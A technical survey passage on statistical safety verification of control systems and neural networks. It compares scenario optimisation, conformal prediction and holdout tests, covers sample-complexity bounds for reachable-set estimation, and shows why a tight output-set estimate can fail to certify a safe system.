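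Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, gives a derivation of the average guarantee that also covers programs with several parameters. The derivation adds the new output to the sample and solves the problem again. If the new output violated the old solution, it must now be either one of the k discarded samples or one of the samples that determine the new solution. A convex program with p parameters has at most p samples that determine its solution, and each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be in one of these two groups, so the average violation probability is at most (k + p)/(N + 1). With p = 1, this is the conformal formula. The argument requires that removing any other sample leaves the solution unchanged, which not every discarding rule ensures. It also bounds only the average, and Calafiore does not claim a bound with confidence 1 − δ at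 the same generality.

For a fixed score and the same k, the three methods therefore have the same failure probability, but their steps come in a different order. In a holdout test, the engineer starts with the set, gets k from the samples, and solves for ε. In conformal prediction and the one-parameter program, the engineer chooses k first and gets the boundary from the samples.

The equivalence does not hold for two sets just because both are labeled 5%. Conformal users often choose k for the average guarantee, while scenario users choose it for the guarantee with confidence. In the example with 100 outputs, the first choice gives k = 4 and the second gives k = 1.

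### When the data choose k

The holdout bound is valid even when k comes from the data, because the set is fixed. The conformal bound lets the data determine the boundary but requires a fixed k. Like any theorem with that requirement, it may not hold if k is chosen from the data.

Suppose a set misses 5% of outputs, and an engineer tests it on 100 new ones. The engineer counts k misses, then applies the conformal formula as if k had been chosen before the test, and reports a violation probability of (k + 1)/101. The reported figure is below the true 5% whenever there are four misses or fewer, which happens 43.6% of the time.

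Coppola and Mazo (2025) show in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that the version with confidence can mislead in the same way. Their example uses two calibration runs, with a score of 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. With k = 1, the conformal method predicts "safe or unsafe" if both runs were unsafe and "safe" otherwise. For ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 25% that the prediction covers at least half of new runs.

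Suppose the system fails 80% of the time. Both calibration runs are unsafe with probability 64%, and the method then predicts "safe or unsafe", which is uninformative but always right, so the promise is kept. In the other 36% of cases, the method predicts "safe", although only 20% of new runs will be safe. Anyone who takes that prediction as evidence that the failure rate is below 50% is wrong every time. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the Clopper–Pearson interval is the right tool for estimating a failure rate.

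Their main target is *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), which aims to verify a set of starting states that a neural network has marked as safe. Lin and Bansal sampled N states from the set, simulated the system from each one, and counted the k runs that became unsafe. They proved a bound in two ways, using scenario optimisation and conformal prediction, and observed that both gave the same binomial bound.

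They also gave a general argument that split conformal prediction is a scenario program. The user chooses an error rate α and discards the ⌊(N + 1)α⌋ − 1 largest scores. The largest remaining score is both the conformal threshold and the solution to the one-parameter program, and both theories give the same distribution for its violation probability. The argument is sound because α does not depend on the sample. O'Sullivan and colleagues later used essentially the same construction.

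Lin and Bansal misapplied it. Their conformal proof sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of unsafe runs they observed, and their scenario proof discards those k runs. But the conformal theorem requires α to be fixed in advance, and the scenario theorem requires the same of the number of discarded runs. O'Sullivan and colleagues object to the scenario proof, and Coppola and Mazo object to the conformal one. Dietrich and colleagues make the same objection in their 2026 comparison, where they say that the number of misses in a holdout test cannot define the conformal error rate.

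These criticisms matter less in practice than they might seem to. Lin and Bansal's final inequality is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid for any set fixed before sampling, so their certificate for a single set holds, though not for the reason they gave. Their statement that the safe share of the set follows a beta distribution determined by k is wrong, because the safe share of a fixed set is a fixed, though unknown, number. If they compare many candidate sets on the same samples, the failure probabilities add up, but with their δ = 10⁻¹⁶, the total for a thousand candidates fixed in advance would still be at most 10⁻¹³.

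An engineer who wants to count misses before moving the boundary needs a correction. Dietrich and colleagues require the conformal guarantee to hold for every possible count from 0 to K at once. They allow each of these K + 1 counts a failure probability of δ/(K + 1), so the total failure probability is at most δ and the bound holds whichever count the engineer observes. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) addresses a related problem, where a user finds the set too large at 95% coverage and settles for 90%. It uses confidence bands that cover the whole distribution of scores, so the user can choose the level after seeing the set's size.

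### The Duffing study of 2026

To measure the downside of the correction, Dietrich and colleagues fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulations of the Duffing oscillator. They compared the holdout test with corrected conformal prediction on fresh samples, using δ = 10⁻⁹ and 50 repetitions. For the conformal method, they took k from the holdout count and moved the boundary accordingly.

| Method | Fresh samples | Average bound on the violation probability | Volume of the set |
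|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 1,500 | 2.26% | 19.5 |
| Conformal, corrected | 1,500 | 2.80% | 19.1 to 19.7 |
| Holdout | 15,000 | 0.73% | 19.5 |
| Conformal, corrected | 15,000 | 0.84% | 19.4 to 19.6 |

The holdout bounds correspond to about five misses in 1,500 samples and about fifty in 15,000, so the ellipse's true miss rate was roughly 0.35%. The correction raised the bound by about a quarter with the smaller sample and by about 15% with the larger one, and the resulting set was almost the same size. Someone who only wants to know how good the fitted ellipse is has no reason to apply the correction.

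The second part of the study compared conformal prediction with the one-parameter scenario program, both at 5%. The original ellipse was much more cautious than that, so both methods could shrink it. With 72,347 fresh samples, the scenario program discarded 3,231, and the two methods produced nearly identical sets, each smaller than the original by about 2.6. With 1,047 samples, the scenario program discarded only six and reduced the volume by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2.

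Most of that difference comes from how the two methods chose k. The conformal method used the average guarantee. The scenario program used a guarantee with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, and Dietrich and colleagues calculated its k from an explicit formula, which for one parameter is

k ≤ εN − √(2εN ln(1/δ)).

This formula is easy to use but looser than the exact binomial condition, which allows more discarded samples for the same guarantee.

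| Fresh samples | Outside the conformal set | Discarded by the explicit formula | Allowed by the exact binomial condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,047 | 51 | 6 | 15 |
| 72,347 | 3,616 | 3,231 | about 3,270 |

With 51 of 1,047 outputs outside it, the conformal set has a probability of about 46% of missing more than 5% of new outputs. At a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, it is certified only for a violation probability of 10%. Dietrich and colleagues chose the sample size to give this result, because they wanted coverage within five percentage points of the 95% target. For the larger sample they wanted coverage within half a percentage point, so the conformal set is certified for a violation probability of 5.5%.

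Dietrich and colleagues conclude that the scenario program provides an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples. But if both methods must meet the same ε and δ and use the exact binomial condition, they choose the same k and need the same number of samples. The difference between the two guarantees also causes a problem for the paper's formal equivalence result, which requires a single ε to be both the conformal average and the level that the scenario formula guarantees with confidence. Equating the two expressions for k gives a negative number of discarded samples whenever δ is below about 0.6. Dietrich and colleagues report that the equations were numerically unstable and relied instead on the large sample, in which the two choices of k are proportionally close.

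### A second property from the same data

When every run is expensive, the fit may use all the samples and leave none for testing. Post-design certification, a method from Carè and colleagues, needs no test set. It adds the samples that lack a second property to those that determined the answer.

The general scenario bound can also cover a second property, such as being safe, if the procedure reports both the fitted set and the number of samples that lack the property. Reproducing this longer answer requires the samples that determine the set and every sample that lacks the property. The longer answer also meets the consistency conditions, because a further sample without the property would raise the count and so change the answer. The bound therefore applies to the combined number of these samples. It limits the probability that a new case violates either the original constraint or the second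 property, so it also limits the probability that a new case violates the second property.

Carè and colleagues applied this to a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain parameters. From 2,000 random combinations of these parameters, they computed a controller and an upper limit of 12.04 on a cost that combines deviations from level flight with control effort. Four samples determined both, so with δ = 10⁻⁷ the probability of violating the design constraint was at most 1.53%. They then asked how often the cost would exceed 80% of the limit. A stricter constraint that rules this out failed for 71 samples. Adding the original four gives at most 75, so the probability of exceeding 80% of the limit was at most 6.94%.

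A holdout test with 71 failures in 2,000 fresh samples would have given about 6.2%. Reusing the data therefore raises this figure by less than one percentage point and saves 2,000 runs.

The second property can also be the engineer's real goal. In another example, Carè and colleagues wanted a pendulum controller that settles quickly without swinging too much, a requirement that is awkward to optimise directly. They optimised an easier substitute on 2,000 samples and checked the real requirement afterwards. Eight samples determined the controller, and adding those that failed the requirement brought the total to 199. With δ = 0.00001, the failure probability was at most 13.91%. When they allowed the pendulum to settle more slowly, the total fell to 14 and the bound to 2.17%. In a third example, they repeated the procedure for 100 cost thresholds to bound the whole distribution of costs. With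 δ = 10⁻⁷ for each threshold, the probability that any of the 100 bounds was wrong was at most 0.00001.

The method requires a consistent procedure and a known subset of the samples that gives the same answer as the full set. Neural network training usually meets neither condition, so a network still needs a holdout test.

### Validation no longer depends on the number of parameters

The formulas for the holdout test and conformal prediction do not contain p. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, a general ellipsoid in 100 dimensions needs about 546,000 samples if the same data are used to fit it and to support its guarantee. Testing an ellipsoid that has already been fitted takes 1,146 fresh samples if none falls outside it.

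The saving is just as large for the Christoffel sets. Devonport and colleagues needed 156,626 simulations because they computed the polynomial and its threshold from the same data. If the engineer computes the polynomial from one batch and sets the threshold at the largest score in another, the threshold is the only parameter fitted to the second batch. For the same ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, that batch needs only 405 samples. Tebjou and colleagues combined Christoffel functions with conformal prediction in 2023.

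The first batch still has to be large enough to produce a good set. If an engineer fits an ellipsoid in 100 dimensions to 20,000 samples, scenario theory guarantees only that it misses at most 26% of outputs on average. It may do much better, but if it does not, a holdout test will only show that its violation probability is too high for the set to be usable. Conformal prediction can enlarge the ellipsoid until it misses only 1% of outputs, but stretching a 100-dimensional ellipsoid by 10% in every direction multiplies its volume by almost 14,000.

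## Recovering the true shape of the output set

The guarantees so far limit how often an output falls outside a set, but not how far outside it falls. Suppose a delivery robot stops within one metre of its target in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, and in the remaining run a sensor fault sends it 40 metres away. An engineer wants a disc that contains the stopping point with probability at least 0.99, and sets δ = 0.00001. A disc has three parameters, so the binomial theorem requires 1,649 runs. The chance that none of them includes the fault is 0.9999^1,649, or about 85%. In that case, the engineer gets a disc with a radius of about one metre, and the guarantee is true because the disc misses well under 1% of runs. But the robot can still stop 39 metres outside the disc, and the guarantee would be the same if the fault sent it 400 metres away.

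In the other 15% of cases, at least one run includes the fault, and the smallest disc around all the stopping points has a radius of about 20.5 metres. This disc is mostly empty, and parts of it are 28 metres from anywhere the robot can stop.

A region can also go unnoticed because it is thin. Suppose the outputs spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 and a spike that is 3 long and 0.01 wide at its base. The spike takes up less than 0.5% of the total area, so a 0.01-cover can leave it out altogether.

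The Hausdorff distance measures both kinds of error. For the output set S and an estimate Ŷ, it is

d_H(S, Ŷ) = max { sup of d(y, Ŷ) over y in S, sup of d(z, S) over z in Ŷ },

where d(y, Ŷ) is the distance from y to the nearest point of Ŷ. The first term is large when the estimate leaves out a distant output, and the second when it includes places far from any output. The stronger goal is to keep this distance at or below a chosen accuracy r with probability at least 1 − δ. (In this section, r is a distance and not a safety level.) *Extent of occurrence reconstruction using a new data-driven support estimator* (2019) describes the Hausdorff distance as a measure of physical proximity, as opposed to measures that compare the content of two sets.

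Recovering the true shape of the output set only makes sense if the outputs are bounded. Gaussian noise can make the output set the whole space, and then every bounded estimate is infinitely far from it.

### Support estimation

Statisticians call this problem support estimation, because the support of the output distribution is the output set. The classical method, from Devroye and Wise's *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support* (1980), puts a ball of the same radius around every sample and takes the union. The radius has to shrink as the number of samples grows, but not so fast that gaps stay open between the balls. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), the mismatch between the union and the true set tends to zero if the radius shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n is the number of dimensions.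 N^(−1/n) is roughly the distance between neighbouring samples when they fill an n-dimensional region.

The balls fill the gaps between the samples, but they extend beyond the true set by up to their radius. *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) points out that they are no more accurate in Hausdorff distance than the samples alone.

The error shrinks at a rate that depends on the shape of the set. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) compares three estimators for smooth sets. A set is smooth in this sense if a ball of some fixed radius can roll along the whole boundary, both inside and outside. The paper also assumes that the density of the samples does not fade to zero at the boundary. One of the estimators, the R-convex hull, is the space left after removing every open ball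 of radius R that contains no sample. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates, ignoring the logarithm.

| Estimator | Hausdorff error shrinks like | Samples needed to halve the error, 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of balls | (ln N / N)^(1/n) | 4 times as many | 1,024 times |
| R-convex hull | N^(−2/(n+1)) | 2.8 times | 45 times |
| Christoffel level set | almost N^(−1/(n+2)) | 16 times | 4,096 times |

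If the true set is convex, the ordinary convex hull of the samples achieves the best possible rate. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) credits this result to Korostelev and Tsybakov.

### The padded convex hull

Lew and Pavone (2021), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, introduced the convex hull of sampled outputs as an estimate of the reachable set and proved that it converges to the convex hull of that set. Their estimate is too small for any finite sample, so Lew, Janson and colleagues (2022) added padding in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*. Their algorithm draws N inputs, runs the system on each one, takes the convex hull of the outputs and extends it by a distance r in every direction.

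The finite-sample bound has two assumptions. The system f must be Lipschitz with a known constant L, which means that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The sampling must also reach the whole boundary of the input set, so that an input falls within r/(2L) of any given boundary point with probability at least Λ. If it takes D balls of radius r/(2L) to cover this boundary, then with probability at least

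1 − D(1 − Λ)^N

the unpadded hull is within Hausdorff distance r of the true hull, and the padded hull contains every possible output. This is stronger than containing 99% of them.

Suppose the inputs come from a square with sides of 0.5, L = 1, r = 0.02 and δ = 0.0001. The boundary is 2 units long, so 100 discs of radius 0.01 cover it. An input drawn uniformly from the boundary lands within 0.01 of any given boundary point with probability at least 0.01. The failure probability is therefore at most 100 × 0.99^N, which falls below 0.0001 at N = 1,375. Lew and colleagues give N = 1,400 for a small neural network controller with the same L, r and δ.

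The proof has a gap because it assumes that every boundary point of the output set comes from a boundary point of the input set. The function x² is a counterexample. It maps inputs between −1 and 1 to outputs between 0 and 1, and the boundary output 0 comes from the input 0, in the middle of the input range. An engineer who sampled only the two endpoints would get the output 1 every time, yet the formula would give a failure probability close to zero. Neural networks can fold their inputs in the same way. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) gives tighter bounds for input sets with smooth boundaries, but only for submersions, a class of smooth functions that cannot fold their inputs like this.

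For other functions, the engineer can sample the whole input set. Dividing the square into 36 × 36 cells gives each cell a diagonal of less than 0.02, and about 21,200 uniform inputs will put at least one in every cell for the same δ. Every possible output is then within 0.02 of a sampled one, so the sampled outputs approximate the true output set without a hull.

Either way, the engineer needs a reliable value of L. Liu and colleagues warn that upper bounds on L for neural networks can take a lot of computation or be very loose, and that estimates from samples may be too low.

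A convex hull contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it fills holes and joins separate pieces. If a drone circles a mast at a distance of 9 to 10 metres, the hull of its positions contains the mast, and the Hausdorff error stays near 9 metres however many samples the engineer draws. Lew and colleagues therefore measure their error against the hull of the output set, and note that control applications usually work with convex sets anyway. In a hardware test, they used 1,000 samples and a padding of 0.03 to steer a planar spacecraft robot whose mass could be anywhere from 10 to 18 kilograms. The robot replanned ten times a second and reached its goal safely, but it hit an obstacle when it used a controller that did not account for the uncertainty.

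### How many samples are enough

Liu and colleagues study the harder problem of recovering the output set itself, with its holes and separate pieces. Their system starts from a random state in a set S₀ and evolves for a time T, and the estimator sees only the endpoints. R now stands for the radius of a ball with the same volume as S₀. They make three assumptions:

- S₀ has no thin parts. Their formal condition implies that every point of S₀ lies in some ball of radius r₀ that fits inside S₀.
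- The dynamics are Lipschitz with constant L, so the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(LT).
- The density of the starting states is at least ρ times that of a uniform distribution over S₀.

Together, these assumptions guarantee that no part of the output set is too improbable to find. At any sufficiently small scale r, the probability that an endpoint lands within r of a given point of the output set is at least

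ρ (r / (2e^(LT)R))^n.

If an estimate leaves out less probability than this, every possible output is within r of the estimate. A coverage guarantee can therefore give Hausdorff accuracy in one direction, but only with a very small ε. For R = 1, r = 0.05, uniform sampling and no stretching by the dynamics, ε would have to be below 0.06% in two dimensions and below about 10⁻¹⁶ in ten.

The density assumption matters in practice. Liu and colleagues used a Christoffel function to estimate a disc-shaped output set from samples. With a million samples, the average Hausdorff error was 0.007 when the density was uniform, 0.06 when it faded to zero with the square of the distance to the edge, and 0.18 when it faded with the fourth power. All three distributions have the same support, so the errors differ only because of how rarely samples land near the edge.

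For the upper bound, they cover the output set with balls of radius r/2 and ask how many samples it takes to hit every ball. If r is at most 2e^(LT)r₀, the answer is

N ≥ (1/ρ)(4e^(LT)R/r)^n [n ln(8e^(LT)R/r) + ln(1/δ)].

With this many samples, any estimate that contains all the sampled endpoints comes within r of every output. To limit the error in the other direction, the engineer also has to know how far the estimate can extend beyond the true set. That distance is zero for the endpoints alone, h for balls of radius h, and dependent on the size of the holes for a convex hull.

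### The lower bound

No estimator based on independent endpoints can avoid the exponential growth. Liu and colleagues prove that if

N < ½ (e^(LT)R/(2r))^n ln(1/(2δ)),

then for every estimator there is a system satisfying the assumptions on which its Hausdorff error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. The theorem requires R to be at least 4r₀ and r to be somewhat smaller than e^(LT)r₀. The table gives both bounds for R = 1, r₀ = 0.25, r = 0.05, δ = 0.05, uniform sampling and no stretching.

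| State dimension | Samples that are too few for any estimator | Samples that are enough for the bare endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 84,000 |
| 4 | 11,500 | 950 million |
| 6 | 1.2 million | 8.8 trillion |
| 8 | 115 million | 7.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 11.5 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |

In this example, each extra dimension multiplies the lower bound by ten. By comparison, fitting a ball that misses at most 1% of outputs in ten dimensions took about 3,100 samples. If the dynamics spread trajectories apart by a factor of e (about 2.7), this multiplies the lower bound by 7 in two dimensions and by 22,000 in ten.

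The proof uses two starting sets that are almost identical. Each is a ball with a small hole of radius slightly more than 2r, but the holes are in different places. A sample identifies the set it came from only if it lands in the other set's hole. In the example, this happens with probability 0.1^n, which is 1% in two dimensions and one in ten billion in ten dimensions. Without such a sample, the estimator has the same data in both cases and must give the same answer. The two output sets are more than 2r apart, so that answer is wrong by more than r for at least one of them. The probability of failure is therefore at least ½(1 − 0.1^n)^N for one of the two sets. In two dimensions, this bound stays above 5% up to N = 229, so the true requirement is about twice the 115 in the table. The table's figure is too low because a rounding step in the formula loses a factor of two.

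The two bounds that Liu and colleagues describe as matching up to logarithmic factors do so only for a fixed dimension. Ignoring logarithms, the upper bound in n dimensions is 2 × 8^n times the lower one, or about two billion times in ten dimensions. The practical requirement could lie anywhere between them.

The lower bound is also a worst case, and it doesn't apply if the engineer knows that the output set has no small holes. If a ball of fixed radius can roll along the outside of the boundary, the number of samples the R-convex hull needs grows roughly like r^(−5.5) in ten dimensions instead of r^(−10), which is still exponential in the dimension but far slower. The bound also assumes that the estimator has no information about the starting set beyond the endpoints. An engineer who runs a simulator normally chooses the starting set, and would know where the hole was.

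### Corners and contracting systems

The assumption about thin parts rules out any starting set with an outward corner, including an ordinary box. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a weaker condition that statisticians call standardness. Every small ball centred in the starting set must have at least a fraction κ of its volume inside the set. This fraction is 1/4 for a square, 1/24 for a 15-degree corner and 2^(−n) for a box in n dimensions. Both new bounds are proportional to 1/(ρκ), so sharp corners and sparse sampling each make the task harder. According to *On standardness and the non-estimability of certain functionals of a set* (2023), an engineer who underestimates κ gets a slower convergence rate.

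For κ = 2^(−n), the new lower bound is 2^n times the old one. In the example, it is about 460 samples in two dimensions and 12 trillion in ten, for a wider family of starting sets. The proof uses two pointed tips instead of the two holes, with one of the tips cut off in each set. The gap between the upper and lower bounds narrows to a factor of 2 × 4^n, again ignoring logarithms.

The second change is to replace L with a constant μ that can be negative when trajectories move closer together. In one experiment, where the states spiralled inwards in a plane, L was about 4, which would allow the error to grow 3,800-fold by time 2. The measured error fell to 13% of its initial value, almost exactly as expected for μ = −1. Even when the system contracts, the samples must still reach every separate piece of the set. With nine small squares as the starting set, the number of samples needed fell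 steadily as the system contracted, then levelled off at 45. By then one sample per square was enough, and it takes 44 random draws to hit all nine squares with probability 95%.

### Adversarial sampling on a robot arm

Since independent sampling scales so badly, an engineer might choose the starting states more carefully. Lew and Pavone proposed adversarial sampling for this purpose. The method simulates the system from a batch of random starting states, then moves each state in the direction that pushes its endpoint further from the centre of all the endpoints, with distance scaled by the endpoints' spread in each direction. It then simulates the system from the moved states and adds the new endpoints to the earlier ones. It can repeat this process.

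Liu and colleagues compared this with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. The state consists of the joint angles and velocities, so it has four, six or eight dimensions. The arms started from small random deviations and moved for one second, and the estimate was the convex hull of up to 3,000 endpoints. The table shows the slope of the error against the number of samples on logarithmic scales. The rerun comes from the October paper by Liu and colleagues, which used a simplified adversarial step and measured the error in only one direction.

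| State dimension | Uniform | Adversarial | Uniform, rerun | Adversarial, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | −0.354 | −0.333 | −0.422 |
| 6 | −0.209 | −0.270 | −0.253 | −0.287 |
| 8 | −0.166 | −0.222 | −0.216 | −0.234 |

A slope of −0.281 means that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples. In eight dimensions, it takes 65 times as many. Adversarial sampling reduces these factors to 7 and 23. According to the first paper's abstract, adversarial sampling improves constants but not the scaling. This understates the results, because a steeper slope means that the error falls faster with sample size over the tested range. The slopes still flatten as the dimension rises, with or without adversarial sampling.

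All of these slopes are steeper than −1/n, the rate in the lower bound. This is consistent with the bound, which concerns the worst system in a family, while these slopes come from particular arms and a limited number of samples.

The benefit also depends on the number of samples. With 3,000 samples, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% for the three arms in the first experiment. With only three, it slightly increased the error for the two longer arms, probably because it concentrated the samples in a few extreme directions. In the rerun, it increased the error at every tested sample size from 2 to 100, and the reduction at 3,000 samples shrank from 59% in four dimensions to 13% in eight.

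The lower bound does not formally cover adversarial sampling because its proof needs independent samples. Each independent run has the same small chance of landing in the one place that distinguishes the two starting sets, so the probability that every run misses it is the product of the individual probabilities of missing. This calculation does not apply to an adaptive method, which chooses later runs using the results of earlier ones. Nobody has proved a corresponding limit for adaptive methods, and Liu and colleagues present the flattening slopes only as an observation. In the proof's example, though, pushing endpoints outwards would do little to reveal a hole in the middle, and a convex hull would fill the hole anyway.

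The earlier coverage guarantees do not apply to adversarial samples either, because these samples are not independent. An engineer can still use them to build a set and then check that set with a holdout test.

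## Why a tight output set can fail to certify a safe system

A cover of the outputs certifies the system if it lies inside the safe set, but a good estimate of the output set can extend outside the safe set even when every output is safe. Anderson and Sojoudi concluded from such examples that output set estimation "may not be adequate for issuing robustness certificates". Whether they are right depends on the shape of the estimate, the safe set, and what the fitting program optimises.

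### The highest level a cover can show

Recall from the first section that the lowest safety level in an ε-cover Ŷ can't exceed the probabilistic level, because the random output lands in Ŷ, and so reaches that lowest level, with probability at least 1 − ε:

r̂(Ŷ) ≤ r̄(ε).

The set H of all points whose safety level is at least r̄(ε) is an ε-cover that always attains this limit. To check that it is an ε-cover, take a sequence of levels below r̄(ε) that increases to r̄(ε). The output reaches each level with probability at least 1 − ε, and it lies in H exactly when it reaches all of them. Each of these events contains the next, so the probability that the output lies in H is the limit of their probabilities, which is also at least 1 − ε. The lowest safety level in H is at least r̄(ε) by construction, and by the inequality, it can't be higher. With a linear safety level s(y) = aᵀy + b, H is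 a half-space whose boundary is parallel to that of the safe set.

Other shapes usually fall short of the limit. For a ball with centre z and radius R,

r̂ = aᵀz + b − R‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The ball extends a distance R from its centre towards the unsafe side, whether or not any outputs go there.

### A network that is always safe

Anderson and Sojoudi illustrate the problem with a network with two inputs and two outputs. It replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The input is spread evenly over a diamond with corners (0,0), (1,1), (2,0) and (1,−1). The network leaves the upper half of the diamond unchanged and moves each point in the lower half straight up to the line between (0,0) and (2,0). The outputs therefore fill the triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (1,1), and half of them lie on its base.

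An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so the safety level is y₂ + 0.5. The lowest level in the triangle is 0.5, which occurs on the base. The probabilistic level r̄(ε) is also 0.5 for any ε below one half, because half the outputs have exactly that level. The network is safe by a wide margin under either definition.

The triangle has a right angle at (1,1), so the smallest disc around it has the base as its diameter. The disc has centre (1,0) and radius 1, so it reaches down to (1,−1). The safety level there is −0.5, so the disc doesn't certify the network.

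A larger disc does. If the centre moves up to (1,c), the radius has to be √(1 + c²) to keep the two base corners inside. The lowest point of the disc is then at height c − √(1 + c²), which is safe if

c + 0.5 ≥ √(1 + c²).

Squaring both sides and cancelling c² gives c ≥ 0.75. At c = 0.75 the radius is 1.25 and the area is 56% larger than that of the smallest disc. The larger disc estimates the output set less accurately but is more useful for certifying safety.

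The example is a criticism of Devonport and Arcak's method, but that method also allows ellipsoids and boxes, and either would have certified the network. The smallest ellipse around the triangle reaches down only to −1/3, and the smallest box stops at the base. But their advantage over the disc depends on the direction of the safety boundary. Suppose instead that an output is safe if y₁ + y₂ is at most 2.5. All the outputs are still safe, since the sum never exceeds 2, but now only the disc certifies the network.

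| Smallest set around the triangle | Area | Lowest level if safe means y₂ ≥ −0.5 | Lowest level if safe means y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 3.14 | −0.50 | 0.09 |
| Ellipse | 2.42 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Axis-aligned box | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| The triangle itself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So a smaller area doesn't imply a better certificate. The certificate depends on how far the set extends beyond the outputs in the unsafe direction. The Hausdorff distance from the previous section limits this overshoot. If an estimate is within a distance d of the output set, its lowest level is at least r* − d‖a‖. The smallest disc is at distance 1 from the triangle, and its lowest level is exactly 1 below r*. When the safety level is linear, the convex hull of the outputs has no overshoot, even if it fills large holes, because a linear function has the same lowest value on a set as on its hull.

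The overshoot can be much larger in high dimensions. If the outputs fill an n-dimensional cube whose faces are at distance 1 from its centre, the smallest ellipsoid around it is, by symmetry, a ball of radius √n. This ball extends √n − 1 beyond the centre of each face, which is 2.2 in 10 dimensions and 9 in 100. If the outputs instead fill a ball of radius 1, the smallest box around them has the same overshoot at its corners.

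### When the smallest set includes the failures

A perfect choice of shape doesn't always help. Suppose the output is a single number. It falls in an unsafe interval of length 0.01 with probability 4%, and otherwise it is uniformly distributed over a safe interval of length 1. The system is safe with probability 96%, so it should pass at ε = 0.05.

Suppose an engineer knows this distribution exactly and looks for the smallest set that contains 95% of the outputs, with no restriction on its shape. The probability density is 4 on the unsafe interval and only 0.96 on the safe one, so the smallest set includes the whole unsafe interval. The other 91% comes from the safe interval, for a total length of 0.958. Taking all 95% from the safe interval would require a length of 0.990. The smallest set is 3% shorter, but it contains unsafe points, so it can't certify the system.

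The failure here comes from the objective. Devonport and Arcak aim to find the smallest set that holds a probability of 1 − ε, and in this example the engineer finds it without error. That set keeps the regions where outputs are densest, whether or not they are safe. If the same 4% of unsafe outputs were spread over an interval longer than about 0.042, they would be less dense than the safe outputs, so the smallest set would exclude them and the engineer could certify the system.

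The same conflict arises when an engineer discards samples. Discarding safe outputs from a sparse region shrinks the set fastest, but certifying the system requires discarding the unsafe ones. Even if the engineer discards only unsafe outputs, a failure rate of 4% is hard to distinguish from 5%. With δ = 0.00001, the engineer needs about 8,200 samples for a 50% chance of certifying this system.

### Weighing safety against size

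Anderson and Sojoudi put both goals into one scenario program. If h(θ) is the set with parameters θ and v(θ) measures its size, the program is

maximise r̂(θ) − λv(θ) subject to yᵢ in h(θ) for i = 1, …, N.

The weight λ determines how much safety level the engineer will give up for a smaller set. With λ = 0 the program considers only safety, and as λ grows it approaches the program of Devonport and Arcak. For a ball with v = R², it becomes

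maximise aᵀz + b − R‖a‖ − λR² subject to ‖yᵢ − z‖ ≤ R for i = 1, …, N.

This is a convex program with n + 1 parameters in n dimensions, and the usual binomial bound applies to any λ fixed in advance.

For the triangle, the best disc can be found by hand. Its centre is at (1,c), and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

1 − c/√(1 + c²) = 2λc.

At c = 0.75, the lowest centre that certifies the network, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 1.5λ. The program therefore certifies the network if λ is at most 4/15, or about 0.27.

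| λ | Height of the centre, c | Radius | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.84 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 0.13 |
| 4/15 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.06 | −0.22 |
| Size only | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |

Anderson and Sojoudi used λ = 0.1 and 0.1-covers, and their disc certified the network. Setting λ to zero would not have worked, because the disc's lowest level approaches 0.5 as the disc grows but never reaches it, so there is no best disc.

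With most other data, λ = 0 causes the opposite problem, because infinitely many balls are equally good. If one sampled output has the lowest safety level, every sufficiently large ball that touches that output from above contains all the others. These balls all give the smallest sampled safety level, as a half-space does. The binomial theorem requires a unique answer, and even a very small positive λ provides one.

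The right λ depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the safety level by 100 and R² by 10,000, so the same disc requires a λ 100 times smaller. An engineer who only wants the smallest ball that certifies the system can avoid λ by minimising R subject to r̂ ≥ 0. For the triangle, this gives the disc with radius 1.25.

### The controller experiment

The main test of the joint program uses the ten-node system, in which each communication link fails with probability 0.2. A graph neural network, which combines the states of linked nodes, computes the control inputs. The output is the state of the first two nodes after 20 time steps. In the simpler version of the test, the output is safe if y₁ is at least −0.05. With discs as covers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, the simple sample-size formula requires 581 runs.

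Without a weight on size, the disc was far larger than the cloud of outputs, so Anderson and Sojoudi describe it as "massively over-conservative". The lowest level was 0.0058. With λ = 1, the disc was much tighter, but the level fell only 7%, to 0.0054. With λ = 100, the disc crossed the safety boundary and the level fell to −0.0061.

All 581 outputs were inside the λ = 0 disc, so each had a safety level of at least 0.0058. The λ = 100 disc therefore extended at least 0.0119 further towards the unsafe side than any sampled output. That disc failed to certify the system even though every run was safe. The same runs would certify the system at an ε of about 2% if the engineer used only the smallest score.

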